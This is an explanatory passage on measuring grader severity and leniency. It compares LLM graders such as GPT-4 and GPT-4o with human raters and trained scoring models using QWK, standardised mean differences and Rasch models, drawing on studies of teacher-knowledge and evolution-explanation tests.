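# Do language models grade written answers more leniently than people and trained scoring models?

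## What grader severity is and how it is measured

Grader severity is the tendency of a person or machine to give lower scores than a chosen reference gives to work of the same quality. Leniency is the tendency to give higher scores. The terms come from research on human examiners, who can agree completely on which essays are better and still differ by a full grade in the scores they give. The same can happen with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which teachers, testing companies and researchers have begun to use to score essays, short answers and explanations. Shifting every score by one point keeps students in the same order but can change who passes. Findings differ on whether LLMs score higher or lower than people do.

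### How a written answer gets its score

When people score responses, much of the work comes before they start reading. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), lists the steps. Test developers write a rubric, which links qualities of a response to numbers on a scale. They also write notes on the task and provide sample responses with comments. Raters study this material, pass a qualifying test and then score responses while supervisors keep checking their accuracy. A rubric may ask for one score for the whole response (holistic scoring) or a separate score for each criterion, such as ideas and grammar (analytic scoring).

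Trained raters still differ. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and language arts tests, shows that two raters gave the same score to short answers worth up to two points between 68% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. When people score an essay in Texas, two of them read it and the state adds their scores together, unless they are more than a point apart on a criterion, in which case an expert decides. The human reference score, to which a machine's score is compared, may thus be one person's mark, a sum, an average or an expert's ruling, and it always contains some error.

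A trained scorer is a machine-learning model that developers fit to human scores. In the version ETS describes, one algorithm extracts features from the response, such as grammatical accuracy, vocabulary sophistication or the presence of certain word sequences. A second algorithm turns these features into a score. Developers tune the second algorithm so that its scores are as close as possible to the human ratings of a training sample.

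An LLM grader works from instructions instead of being trained on human scores for that task. The user gives a general-purpose model the task, the rubric, the response and sometimes a few scored examples, and the model writes out a score. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) used ten LLMs this way. A certified rater for the Advanced Placement Chinese exam, an American test of college-level Chinese, gave the models scoring guidance and sample responses, and the models scored 120 pieces of writing by 30 college students.

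### Offset, compression and the sign

The simplest measure of severity is the offset, which is the mean machine score minus the mean human score on the same responses. The machine is more lenient than the human graders if the offset is positive and more severe if it is negative. Score inflation is a positive offset, either over all responses or within a group of them, such as the weakest essays.

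Compression means that a grader's scores are less spread out than people's and cluster near the middle of the scale. A compressed grader scores weak work too high and strong work too low, so its offset can be zero if these errors cancel.

Papers differ on whether a positive number means lenient or severe, so results are easy to read backwards. The Texas Education Agency subtracts the machine's mean from the human mean. On one third-grade question, people averaged 0.83 points and the machine 0.88, so the agency lists the difference as negative even though the machine was more lenient. In Rasch-type rating models, severe raters usually have positive values. Both kinds of figure need their signs reversed before they can be compared with an offset.

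### Why a good agreement figure can go with a large shift

Most studies of machine scoring report how well the machine agrees with people, and the most common measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. To see what QWK can miss, suppose people score five essays 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, and two machines score them as follows.

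| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.02 |
| Grader A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.4 | 1.02 |
| Grader B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.49 |

Grader A adds one point to every human score. Its offset is +1, and its correlation with the human scores is 1, because adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation. Grader B has an offset of 0 and a correlation of about 0.88, but it gives no scores below 3 or above 4.

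QWK is one minus a ratio:

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The observed part uses the two scores that each essay received. The chance part pairs every human score with every machine score, regardless of which essay they belong to. It equals the variance of the human scores, plus the variance of the machine scores, plus the square of the offset. The squared distances of the five human scores from their mean of 3.4 sum to 5.2, so their variance is 1.04.

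For Grader A, every difference is 1, so the observed part is 1. The chance part is 1.04 + 1.04 + 1 = 3.08, and QWK is 1 − 1/3.08, or about 0.68. For Grader B, the differences are +1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, so the observed part is 2/5 = 0.4. The variance of its scores is 0.24, so the chance part is 1.04 + 0.24 + 0 = 1.28. QWK is then 1 − 0.4/1.28, or about 0.69.

So a machine that inflates every essay by a full point and one with no inflation on average have QWKs only 0.01 apart. QWK also doesn't distinguish leniency from harshness. A harsh grader that takes a point off every essay, giving 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, has the same QWK as Grader A, 0.68, because squaring a difference removes its sign. A one-point shift also lowers QWK less when the essays are more varied. If the scores were spread twice as widely, on a longer scale, the same shift would leave QWK at about 0.89.

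The standardised mean difference (SMD) does show whether the machine scores higher or lower than people on average. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the machine mean minus the human mean, divided by either the standard deviation of the human scores or a pooled standard deviation. Dividing by the spread makes a four-point question comparable with a hundred-point one. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets the usual limit, which is that the SMD should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction. It also sets two other common rules, that QWK or the correlation should reach 0.70 and that the machine's QWK with people should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two people.

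Grader A has an SMD of 1/1.02, or 0.98, more than six times the limit. Grader B has an SMD of 0 and passes, even though it gives the worst essay a point too much and the best a point too little. The SMD should therefore be read alongside the standard deviations. Casabianca and colleagues use a formula that splits a machine's squared error into parts due to imperfect correlation, a shift in the mean and the wrong spread. For the five essays, Grader A's squared error of 1 comes entirely from the shift in the mean. Of Grader B's squared error of 0.4, about 0.23 comes from imperfect correlation, 0.17 from a spread that is too narrow and none from the mean.

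### Severity in a rating model

Comparing means works when the machine and the people have scored the same responses. In large examinations raters usually see different ones, and a low average may then come from a harsh rater or from a weak batch of essays. The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical model that separates the two. In the form that Jiao and colleagues use, it reads

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − τ − δ − β(k)

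Here P(k) is the probability that the response gets score k, and P(k−1) the probability that it gets one point less. The left side is the log-odds of a score of k rather than k−1. On the right, θ is the quality of the work (strictly, the ability of the student), τ the severity of the rater and δ the difficulty of the task. The last term, β(k), allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others. Leaving that term aside, the log-odds of the higher score equal quality minus severity minus difficulty.

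The unit of severity is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. If one rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, a rater who is one logit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, would give the 4 about 27% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues compared the severity of twelve raters. For holistic scores, Google's Gemini 2.0 was the most severe, at +1.25 logits, and one of the two people was the most lenient, at −0.81. This gap of about two logits is large. If that person were equally likely to give an answer either of two neighbouring scores, Gemini 2.0 would choose the higher of the two about 11% of the time. The other person was at −0.20, so two certified raters of the same exam differed by 0.61 logits, about twice the study's 0.3-logit threshold for a difference worth attention.

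These values are relative to the average of all raters, which the model sets to zero, and ten of the twelve raters here were machines. The study places ChatGPT 3.5, at −0.37, on the lenient side relative to this panel. Compared with the average of the two people, which is about −0.5, it was slightly severe, as were all the other LLMs. Its mean holistic score of 3.62, on a scale from 0 to 6, made it more lenient than one certified human rater, whose mean was 3.49, and more severe than the other, whose mean was 3.93.

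A single severity value can also hide differences between tasks. ChatGPT 3.5 gave scores about 0.7 points above the human average on one email-writing task and about 0.8 points below it on the other. A sample of 30 students is too small to show how these models grade writing in general, but the result is a reason for caution about any claim that a model is lenient across tasks.

### Why a trained scorer starts level with people

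Many trained scorers predict human scores by least squares, which makes their offset on the training data zero. In the simplest case, the model predicts the human score h from one feature x as m = a + bx, with the intercept a and the slope b chosen to minimize the sum of the squared errors (h − m)². If the errors averaged +0.2, raising a by 0.2 would make the sum smaller, so the line would not be the best fit. The errors at the best fit must therefore average zero. The same argument holds with a hundred features.

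Compression follows from choosing the b that fits best. At that b, the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, because otherwise a different b would fit better. The variance of the human scores is therefore the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors, so unless the predictions are perfect, they vary less than the human scores. The standard deviation of the predictions equals that of the human scores multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores.

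Both properties appear when the five human scores are fitted with Grader B's scores as the feature. The least-squares line is m = −2.83 + 1.83x, which turns B's 3s into 2.67 and its 4s into 4.5. The fitted scores have a mean of 3.4, the same as the human scores. Their standard deviation is 0.90, up from 0.49 for B's original scores, and equals the correlation (0.88) times the human standard deviation (1.02). But the essay that people scored 2 still gets 2.67, and the one they scored 5 gets 4.5.

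Real engines can behave very much like this. ETS reports on two versions of an essay-scoring engine whose scores had correlations of 0.72 and 0.78 with human scores. The human scores had a standard deviation of 0.96, so under least squares the expected machine standard deviations were 0.69 and 0.75. The actual ones were 0.70 and 0.75. After rounding, the machine scores included more in the middle of the scale and fewer 1s and 5s than the human scores.

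Not every such narrowing is a defect, though. Human scores vary partly because raters make errors, so a grader without those errors would have a narrower spread than any one person. In one case reported by Casabianca and colleagues, this seems to explain all of the narrowing. On a question that asked pupils to describe a picture, the first rater's scores had a standard deviation of 0.63 and the machine's had one of 0.57. The correlation between two raters was 0.823, so by the standard formula (0.63 times the square root of 0.823), the standard deviation without rater error would also be 0.57.

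Developers who want the full human spread can rescale the machine scores to match the human mean and standard deviation. Some trained scorers do not use least squares. The Texas engine, for example, calculates a probability for each possible score and assigns the most probable one. Its standard deviations were almost the same as the human ones on short answers, and slightly smaller in 12 of 16 comparisons on essays.

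The zero offset applies to the training sample and may not hold for a new population. When the features capture quality imperfectly, the model pulls its predictions towards the average of the students it was trained on, so it tends to score a stronger group too low and a weaker group too high. The offset can also change if a group differs in something the model relies on, such as length, without differing in quality. Human scoring can change too. ETS points out that raters drift over time, while an unchanged engine gives the same response the same score every year.

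Texas deals with this by refitting its models during each test period on new responses and human scores. In spring 2024, the average SMD on short answers that the developers had held back from the fitting was −0.02, which in the agency's notation means the machine was more lenient by 0.02 standard deviations. But on the third-grade question mentioned above, the machine was more lenient by 0.06 on the held-back responses and by 0.13, close to the limit, on the full random sample of about 34,000.

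An LLM grader has no intercept fitted to human scores for the task. Its average may happen to be close to the human average, but the procedure doesn't ensure this, nor does it make the spread of the grader's scores depend on their correlation with human scores. In Jiao and colleagues' study, ten LLMs worked with guidance from the same rater, and their mean holistic scores ranged from 2.52 to 3.62. If a trained scorer's average were a full point too low on its own training data, that would be evidence of a programming error, but a prompted model can be that far off without one.

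### Regression to the mean

Studies often sort essays by their human score and report that the machine scored the weak ones too high and the strong ones too low. Regression to the mean can produce part of that pattern even when the second grader is no worse than the first. Some essays receive an extreme score because of grading error, and a second grader is unlikely to repeat the same error.

Two equally severe markers can appear to differ in severity when essays are grouped by the first marker's scores. In a hypothetical set of 400 essays, 100 deserve a 2, 200 deserve a 3 and 100 deserve a 4. Each marker gives the deserved score 80% of the time, one point too few 10% of the time and one point too many 10% of the time. The first marker gives a 2 to 100 essays, of which 80 deserve it and 20 deserve a 3. The second marker will give those 100 essays an average of about 2.2, and so appears lenient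 by 0.2 points. On the essays that first got a 4, the second marker appears harsh by 0.2 points. The effect is larger for the ten essays that first got a 1, which all deserve a 2. The second marker will give them about a 2 on average, and so appears lenient by a whole point.

If the essays are sorted by the second marker's scores instead, the first marker looks lenient on the lowest-scored essays. Another check is to compare the spread of the scores. Both markers' scores have the same standard deviation in this example, whereas a grader who compressed the scale would have a smaller one. The cleanest remedy requires two independent human scores for each essay, one to sort the essays into weak and strong and the other as the reference for calculating the offset.

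### What 65 studies of agreement leave open

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the widest collection of results on LLM essay scoring. It covers 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Forty reported QWK and twenty reported a correlation. The QWK values ranged from −0.10 to 0.97. Excluding extremes, Li and colleagues put the typical range at 0.30 to 0.80 for both QWK and correlations. They did not calculate an average because the studies used different indices and some reported only their best result while others reported dozens.

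Some of the variation came from the instructions. In one study, adding example essays to the prompt raised ChatGPT's QWK from 0.14 to 0.53 and Google Bard's from −0.10 to 0.32. The studies mostly used models that have since been replaced, with GPT-4 in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22.

None of these figures shows whether a grader is lenient or harsh. Li and colleagues follow a convention that calls a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "good", and on the five essays above that label would apply to the grader that adds a point, the grader that takes one off and the grader that gives only 3s and 4s. The correlations are even less useful here, since the generous and harsh graders would both score a perfect 1. The synthesis also included only studies that reported at least one numerical index of agreement. A study that gave only the mean scores of the machine and the people would not have qualified,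 even though the difference between those means is the offset.

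## Teachers' answers about classroom videos: GPT-4 lenient, a trained model strict

Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, placed three people, a trained scoring model and GPT-4 on a single severity scale. GPT-4 was by far the most lenient of the five, and the trained model was the strictest by a small margin.

### The test and its graders

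The test measures pedagogical content knowledge, which is a teacher's knowledge of how to teach a particular subject. For the test, 187 American K-12 science teachers each watched three short clips of other teachers' lessons. In one clip, fourth-graders discuss air resistance. In the other two, fifth-graders try to explain why water forms on a cold soda can and what happens during distillation. After each clip, the teachers answered two questions. Task I asked what they noticed about the students' ideas, and Task II asked what they noticed about how the teacher in the video responded to those ideas. This produced 561 answers per task, each scored 0 or 1.

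*A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* (Zhai, Haudek and colleagues, 2021) describes the test in more detail and gives the scoring rules. To get a 1 on Task I, an answer had to refer to the students' thinking and connect it to the scientific vocabulary of the topic. To get a 1 on Task II, an answer had to make an observation about how the teacher responded to the students' thinking and discuss a purpose for that response.

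The paper's supplement, *Construct Irrelevant Variance*, prints sample answers. On Task I, one person wrote that the students in the distillation clip seemed comfortable with the science and could explain it from their diagram, and got a 0. Another wrote that the students used the diagram well but struggled to say how the molecules were moving, and got a 1. On Task II, a person who got a 0 for the air resistance clip complained that the teacher gave little positive feedback and dwelt on the meanings of words. The answer that got a 1 described the teacher using a familiar experience to help students think about resistance. The complaint is on topic and fairly detailed, but it gives no purpose for what the teacher did. (For the distillation clip, the supplement prints the same Task II answer under both scores, presumably by mistake.)

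People found Task II much harder to score than Task I. The kappa between pairs of raters was 0.43 to 0.52 on Task II, compared with 0.87 to 0.88 on Task I. Yang and colleagues report that all three raters scored every answer, but Zhai and colleagues report that two of the three did. In both accounts, the raters settled their disagreements by discussion.

The trained scorer came from earlier work on the same test. BSCS Science Learning, an American science education organisation, says in *PCKlex and ArguLex* that the aim was to build software that scores teachers' writing as accurately and reliably as human experts do. Yang and colleagues report that Zhai, Haudek and colleagues (2020) trained a model on answers that people had already scored. Its kappa with the human scores was 0.805 on Task I and 0.570 on Task II. (For 0/1 scores, kappa and QWK are the same.) The Task II figure is slightly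 higher than the agreement between any two human raters. That can happen if the model was compared with the scores the raters settled on together, which probably contain less error than one person's.

GPT-4 had no such training. Its prompt restated the rubric and included instructions to look for relevant cues, such as references to student ideas or teacher responses, and check them against scientific concepts or teaching moves. The prompt also included three scored examples with short justifications. GPT-4 returned a 0 or a 1 with a brief explanation.

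### From logits to probabilities

Yang and colleagues fitted a Rasch-type model to each task, with separate effects for the teacher, the video, the grader and the combination of grader and video. They call the grader effects "severity" values, but a higher value means a more lenient grader. (Zhai and colleagues use the opposite sign in the 2021 paper.) The table gives these values and the chance that each grader would give a 1 to an answer that the average human rater has a 20% chance of giving a 1.

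| Grader | Task I, logits | Task I, chance of a 1 | Task II, logits | Task II, chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater BD | −0.23 | 20% | −0.69 | 23% |
| Rater AG | −0.28 | 19% | −1.27 | 15% |
| Rater ZB | −0.23 | 20% | −0.70 | 23% |
| Trained scorer | −0.37 | 18% | −1.60 | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 45% | 5.19 | 99% |

The percentages are calculated relative to the human average. On Task I, that average is (−0.23 − 0.28 − 0.23)/3, or about −0.25, so GPT-4 is 0.93 + 0.25 = 1.18 logits more lenient than the average person. A 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Adding 1.18 logits multiplies the odds by e^1.18, or about 3.2, raising them to about 0.81. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.81/1.81, or about 45%. The trained scorer is 0.12 logits stricter than the average person, which multiplies the odds by about 0.88 and lowers the chance to 18%.

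On Task II the human average is −0.89, and GPT-4 is about 6.08 logits above it. This difference multiplies the odds of credit by more than 400, so an answer with a 20% chance from the average person (odds of 0.25) would have about a 99% chance with GPT-4 (odds of about 109). Even an answer with a 2% chance from the average person would have about a 90% chance with GPT-4. The trained scorer is 0.71 logits below the human average, which roughly halves the odds and lowers the 20% chance to 11%.

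A fixed gap in logits changes a probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. On Task I, GPT-4's gap of 1.18 logits raises a 20% chance by 25 percentage points but a 95% chance by only about 3. The effect on the average score therefore depends on how many answers are borderline.

Yang and colleagues do not report what share of the answers each grader credited, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. In the 2021 analysis, the share of 1s mostly lay between 30% and 70%, so suppose that the average person credits half the answers. The teachers' ability varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.3 logits on Task I and 2.7 on Task II, so many answers are too clearly good or bad for a modest difference in severity to change their score. If ability follows a normal distribution, GPT-4 would credit about 62% of the answers on Task I and 97% on Task II, while the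 trained scorer would credit about 49% and 41%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the offsets would be +0.12 and +0.47 for GPT-4, and −0.01 and −0.09 for the trained scorer.

GPT-4's leniency on Task I is noticeable but moderate, and on Task II its scores would be close to useless. If people credit half the answers and a machine credits 97% of them, the two can agree on at most 53%. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa could be no higher than 0.06. Yang and colleagues don't give a kappa for GPT-4. They write that its leniency fits earlier work in which LLMs gave higher scores and aligned better with human judgement, but a grader that credits 97% of answers can't align well with people who reject half of them.

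All of this assumes that each rater is equally severe towards every person and item, as in the standard Rasch model described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). If GPT-4 was more generous to some kinds of answer than to others of the same quality, the model would still represent this mainly as one large shift. The conversion from 20% to 99% is therefore what the fitted model implies for a typical answer, and the true figure for a particular weak answer could differ.

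### One grader accounts for most of the rater variance

Yang and colleagues emphasise how much the graders differ on Task II. The variance between graders was 0.249 on Task I and 6.343 on Task II, almost as large as the variance between teachers (7.081). Yang and colleagues suggest that judging how a teacher responds to students takes more interpretation than spotting references to student thinking, so graders have more room to apply the rubric differently.

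The human raters differed more in severity on Task II than on Task I, but GPT-4 accounts for nearly all of the increase in variance. The five published severity values have a variance of about 0.24 on Task I and 6.4 on Task II, close to the model's own figures. Without GPT-4, the variances fall to about 0.003 and 0.15. The 2021 analysis, which included only the three people, found almost the same variances, 0.001 and 0.128.

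In both analyses, the three people were also about equally severe on Task I, and one of them was about 0.6 logits stricter than the other two on Task II. GPT-4's greater leniency is therefore unlikely to come from an odd choice of human standard. If the 20% chance in the example were for BD, the most lenient of the three, rather than for the average person, GPT-4's chance on Task II would still be about 99%.

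On Task II, GPT-4 and the trained scorer varied less from one video to another than people did, and Yang and colleagues treat this as a sign of stability. That may be right for the trained scorer. But GPT-4 gave almost every answer a 1, which left it little room to vary between videos, so its apparent stability could be a side effect of its leniency.

### How strict the trained scorer was

The evidence that the trained scorer is strict is much weaker. On Task I, its value is −0.37, which is 0.09 logits below that of AG, the strictest person. If AG had a 20% chance of crediting an answer, the trained scorer would have about a 19% chance. On Task II, it is 0.33 logits below AG, and the same 20% would become about 15%. That gap is smaller than the 0.58 logits between AG and BD, the most lenient person.

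Yang and colleagues give no standard errors or intervals for these values. The 2021 analysis gives standard errors of about 0.09 logits for two of the people on Task II. If the errors in the newer analysis were about as large and independent of each other, the standard error of the difference between two graders would be about 0.13 logits. The gap between the trained scorer and AG would then be less than one standard error on Task I and about two and a half on Task II. This is a rough guide, because the spread in the teachers' ability is much larger in the newer model, and its errors are likely to be larger too.

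The trained scorer seems to have matched the people on Task I and been a little stricter than them on Task II, perhaps because a classifier that always chooses the more probable score doesn't give the rarer score often enough. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2020 study also found the machine stricter than people, but this isn't independent support because the newer paper reanalyses data from the same project.

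### Why GPT-4 might have been so lenient

Yang and colleagues suggest that LLMs may apply scoring criteria more flexibly because they represent meaning more broadly, while older trained models depend more on fixed features of the text. They didn't test this, and they write that they do not fully understand the difference. Flexibility could explain lenient scores for answers that make the right point in unusual words, but it doesn't obviously explain why the gap between GPT-4 and people, in logits, would be about five times as large on Task II as on Task I.

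The scoring rules offer another possible explanation. Task II asks how the teacher in the video responded to the students, so almost every answer will mention a teacher response. The rule for human scorers also requires a purpose for that response. The prompt told GPT-4 to look for cues such as references to teacher responses and then to check that they fitted with teaching moves. If GPT-4 treated such a reference as sufficient and gave little weight to the purpose, it would credit nearly every answer, including the complaint about feedback and word meanings that people scored 0. A similar shortcut would cause fewer errors on Task I if GPT-4 still looked for scientific terms, which are easier to spot than a purpose.

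This is also speculation, but it would be easy to test by having GPT-4 score the two requirements separately and checking which one it credits more often than people do. If it turned out to be ignoring the purpose, a clearer instruction might remove much of the leniency. Yang and colleagues used one prompt design, adapted to each task, and did not report results for other wordings, so their severity values describe the combination of GPT-4 and that prompt.

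### How far the result can be trusted

The finding that GPT-4 is more lenient than people looks secure for these answers and this prompt. It was more lenient than every human grader on both tasks, by at least 1.16 logits on Task I and 5.88 on Task II. If anything, the statistical method makes these gaps look smaller, because it treats the graders as a sample from a larger population and pulls each grader's estimated leniency towards the average.

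The exact size of the estimate, 5.19, is less certain because it depends on the few answers that GPT-4 scored 0. If GPT-4 credited 97% of 561 answers, it gave only about 17 zeros. A handful more or fewer would change the estimate noticeably, though it would still be very high.

The model's reported fit also has a problem. Five graders scoring 561 answers produce 2,805 scores. A model that treats each score as a coin toss has a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data) of −1,944. Yang and colleagues' model includes the coin-toss model as a special case, so its best fit should be at least as good, but they report −2,548 for Task I and −2,158 for Task II, which are both worse. Either the analysis used more scores than the described design would produce, perhaps because some rows were duplicated, or the reported figures contain an error. Duplicated rows wouldn't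 by themselves turn a strict grader into a lenient one, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact estimates.

The study also tested only one LLM, so it can't show whether the leniency was specific to GPT-4 or common among LLM graders, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times. Han and Zheng (2026) also used a many-facet Rasch model to compare human raters with a system called AutoMarkGPT, and found that the system generally gave higher scores. But Jiao and colleagues found that LLMs including ChatGPT 4 were more severe than the average human rater.

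## Students' science explanations: general models against a purpose-built classifier

In the classroom-video study, answers could only gain credit, so a grader that gave credit too readily was always lenient. Some science tests also record misconceptions, and a grader that marks misconceptions too readily can make students look worse. *Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations* (Pan and Nehm, 2025) compared general models with a trained scorer on a test of this kind.

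The researchers used 1,000 explanations that undergraduates had written for a test called ACORNS. Its questions describe an evolutionary change, such as a plant containing a chemical that its ancestors lacked, and ask how a biologist would explain it. Experts marked whether each explanation contained each of nine ideas. Six are scientifically sound: variation between individuals, heritability, competition, limited resources, differential survival (some individuals survive and reproduce more than others) and non-adaptive causes such as genetic drift. The other three are misconceptions: that organisms change because they need to, that traits come and go through use or disuse, and that evolution consists of individuals acclimatising to their surroundings. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.81 for every idea, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

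Checking each of 1,000 explanations for nine ideas takes 9,000 decisions. GPT-4o, the best of the LLMs, differed from the experts on 703 of them (7.8%), while EvoGrader, the trained scorer, differed on 160 (1.8%).

### A classifier built from word counts

Moharreri, Ha and Nehm (2014) describe EvoGrader, a free online service. It counts how often each word occurs in an explanation and ignores word order. A separate classifier for each idea gives every word a weight and uses the weights to determine whether the idea is present. For some ideas, EvoGrader also counts pairs of words, because phrases such as "had to" help identify reasoning based on need.

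The weights come from 10,270 explanations by 2,978 people, ranging from students not studying biology to professors of evolutionary science. Two people scored the explanations at about four minutes each, or roughly 685 hours in total.

The LLMs had no such preparation. Pan and Nehm used a zero-shot prompt, meaning one without scored examples. They told the model to act as a helpful teacher's assistant, gave it the rubric text for one idea and specified the output format. They tested GPT-4o and several open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 2 and versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1. The open-weight models averaged between 73% and 85% accuracy, compared with about 92% for GPT-4o. Pan and Nehm call their prompts very basic, and all of these models have since been replaced, so the results don't show how well LLMs could do this task now.

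### The same mistake can raise or lower a score

A false positive occurs when the machine detects an idea that the experts did not find, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that they did. If the idea is sound, a false positive is lenient because the student gets undeserved credit, and a false negative is severe. The reverse is true if the idea is a misconception.

Both kinds of false positive occurred in one answer that Pan and Nehm print, about the plant chemical. The experts found variation, limited resources, differential survival and the misconception about need. GPT-4o detected all of these, but it also credited heritability and competition and reported the misconception about acclimatising. If each sound idea earns a point and each misconception costs one, the experts' score is 2 and GPT-4o's is 3. (This takes True and False in the printed example to mean present and absent.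 The caption says they mean accurate and inaccurate, but then EvoGrader would have made five mistakes on this answer alone.)

### Which way GPT-4o erred

The paper doesn't report false positives and false negatives separately. Its precision and recall are macro averages (each is the mean of one figure for "present" and another for "absent"), so they don't directly show which error was more common. But for each idea, accuracy, precision and recall give three equations in three unknowns: the number of the 1,000 answers that contained the idea according to the experts, the number of false positives and the number of false negatives.

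For the misconception about acclimatising, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.830, or 170 errors in 1,000 answers. The published scores imply that the experts found the misconception in about 97 answers, and that GPT-4o found it in 70 of those and in 143 others. GPT-4o therefore detected 72% of the answers that had the misconception and correctly reported none in 84% of the rest, which average to the published recall of 0.78. It was right in 33% of the cases where it reported the misconception and 97% of the cases where it didn't, which average to the published precision of about 0.65.

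The table gives the published averages for GPT-4o and the approximate error counts that follow from them.

| Idea | Precision | Recall | False positives | False negatives | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 0.925 | 0.926 | 34 | 33 | About even |
| Heritability | 0.915 | 0.880 | 18 | 32 | Severe |
| Competition | 0.955 | 0.999 | 2 | 0 | About even |
| Limited resources | 0.892 | 0.949 | 53 | 7 | Lenient |
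| Differential survival | 0.862 | 0.852 | 122 or 28 | 28 or 122 | Unclear |
| Non-adaptive causes | 0.806 | 0.921 | 15 | 4 | Lenient |
| Misconception: acclimatising | 0.647 | 0.780 | 143 | 27 | Severe |
| Misconception: need | 0.820 | 0.867 | 90 | 35 | Severe |
| Misconception: use and disuse | 0.796 | 0.913 | 30 | 7 | Severe |

Differential survival has two solutions because macro averages stay the same if "present" and "absent" are swapped. For the other ideas, earlier ACORNS data rule out one solution, since each idea appeared in well under half of the answers. For differential survival, the two solutions are 49% and 51%. The idea appeared in 46% of the ACORNS answers that Moharreri and colleagues tested, which favours 49% and therefore leniency, but isn't enough to settle the question.

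GPT-4o was clearly severe on misconceptions, finding about 58 per 100 answers where the experts found about 38. On sound ideas, it was lenient by about 0.14 ideas per answer if it was lenient on differential survival, and severe by about 0.05 if it wasn't. Subtracting misconceptions from sound ideas makes GPT-4o severe in both cases, by 0.05 points per answer in the first and 0.24 in the second. So a teacher who counted only sound ideas might find GPT-4o generous, while one who also deducted points for misconceptions would find it slightly harsh or about level with the experts.

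The open-weight models show the same tendency more strongly. By the same calculation, Gemma 2 was much more severe than the experts, detecting the misconception about acclimatising in almost 80% of answers when they found it in 10%. The smallest Llama 3.1 was much more lenient, crediting competition in about 74% of answers when the experts found it in 2%. Both models seem to have accepted very weak evidence that an idea was present. Pan and Nehm suggest that LLMs see little student writing of this kind in training, and that words such as "adapt" mean different things in everyday speech and in biology. That could explain why a model would report a misconception whenever a student wrote loosely about adaptation.

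The published figures are inconsistent in two places. The accuracies in the table imply that GPT-4o made about 680 errors, not 703. The experts found heritability in 15% of answers according to GPT-4o's figures but 17% according to EvoGrader's, so the two systems may not have scored exactly the same answers. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the direction of the errors on misconceptions.

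### EvoGrader on unfamiliar answers

EvoGrader's fourfold advantage over GPT-4o may be partly due to having been trained on some of the same answers. Pan and Nehm took their 1,000 answers from earlier studies and don't say whether any were in EvoGrader's training data. In their test, EvoGrader made no errors on competition or on use and disuse. When Moharreri and colleagues tested it on 1,100 new ACORNS answers, it missed about 16% of the cases of use and disuse. Their agreement rates imply about 283 errors per 9,000 decisions on those answers, and about 369 per 9,000 on another 1,100 answers to a different researcher's question about orchid leaves. The higher rate is still only a little over half of GPT-4o's 703, but the gap is much smaller than the one Pan and Nehm report.

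On the orchid question, EvoGrader missed ideas more often than it detected ones that weren't there. When it credited an answer with mentioning limited resources, it was almost always right, but it missed 27% of the answers that mentioned them, perhaps because students used words that were rare in the training answers. Overall, it found about 0.15 fewer sound ideas and about 0.08 fewer misconceptions per answer than people did, which made it more severe on sound ideas and more lenient on misconceptions. GPT-4o probably showed the opposite pattern.

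A trained scorer's direction can also change from one new question to the next. Wiser, Mead and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human and Automated Evaluation of Open-Ended Student Responses*, used EvoGrader on two questions that it had not been trained on, with 68 answers to one and 72 to the other. It found fewer misconceptions than people did on both. It found fewer sound ideas on a question about how microbes evolve resistance to antibiotics, and more on a question about how a mushroom species loses its poison. (The paper gives totals of 5 misconceptions for EvoGrader and 90 for people on the antibiotic question, but 90 is too many to fit its own significance test, so only the direction is usable.)

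Part of the leniency on the mushroom question arose because EvoGrader detects ideas without checking whether they address the question, while the human graders gave no credit for sound ideas that didn't. One student, for example, explained how mushrooms might become poisonous, which is the opposite of what the question asked.

### Rubrics that a model wrote for itself

Error counts show whether a grader is too lenient or too harsh, but not how it arrives at a score. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) investigated this by asking an LLM to write its own scoring rules and comparing them with human ones. They used Mixtral-8x7B, which was then among the strongest freely available models but is now far out of date.

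Middle-school students answered 12 questions that required them to explain scientific phenomena, mostly in physics. In one, they explained what happens to particles of water and red dye when a sweet is dropped into cold, lukewarm and hot water. Human experts had written an analytic rubric for each question, with an average of 2.25 rules. A typical rule was that the molecules must move slowly in cold water and faster in hot water.

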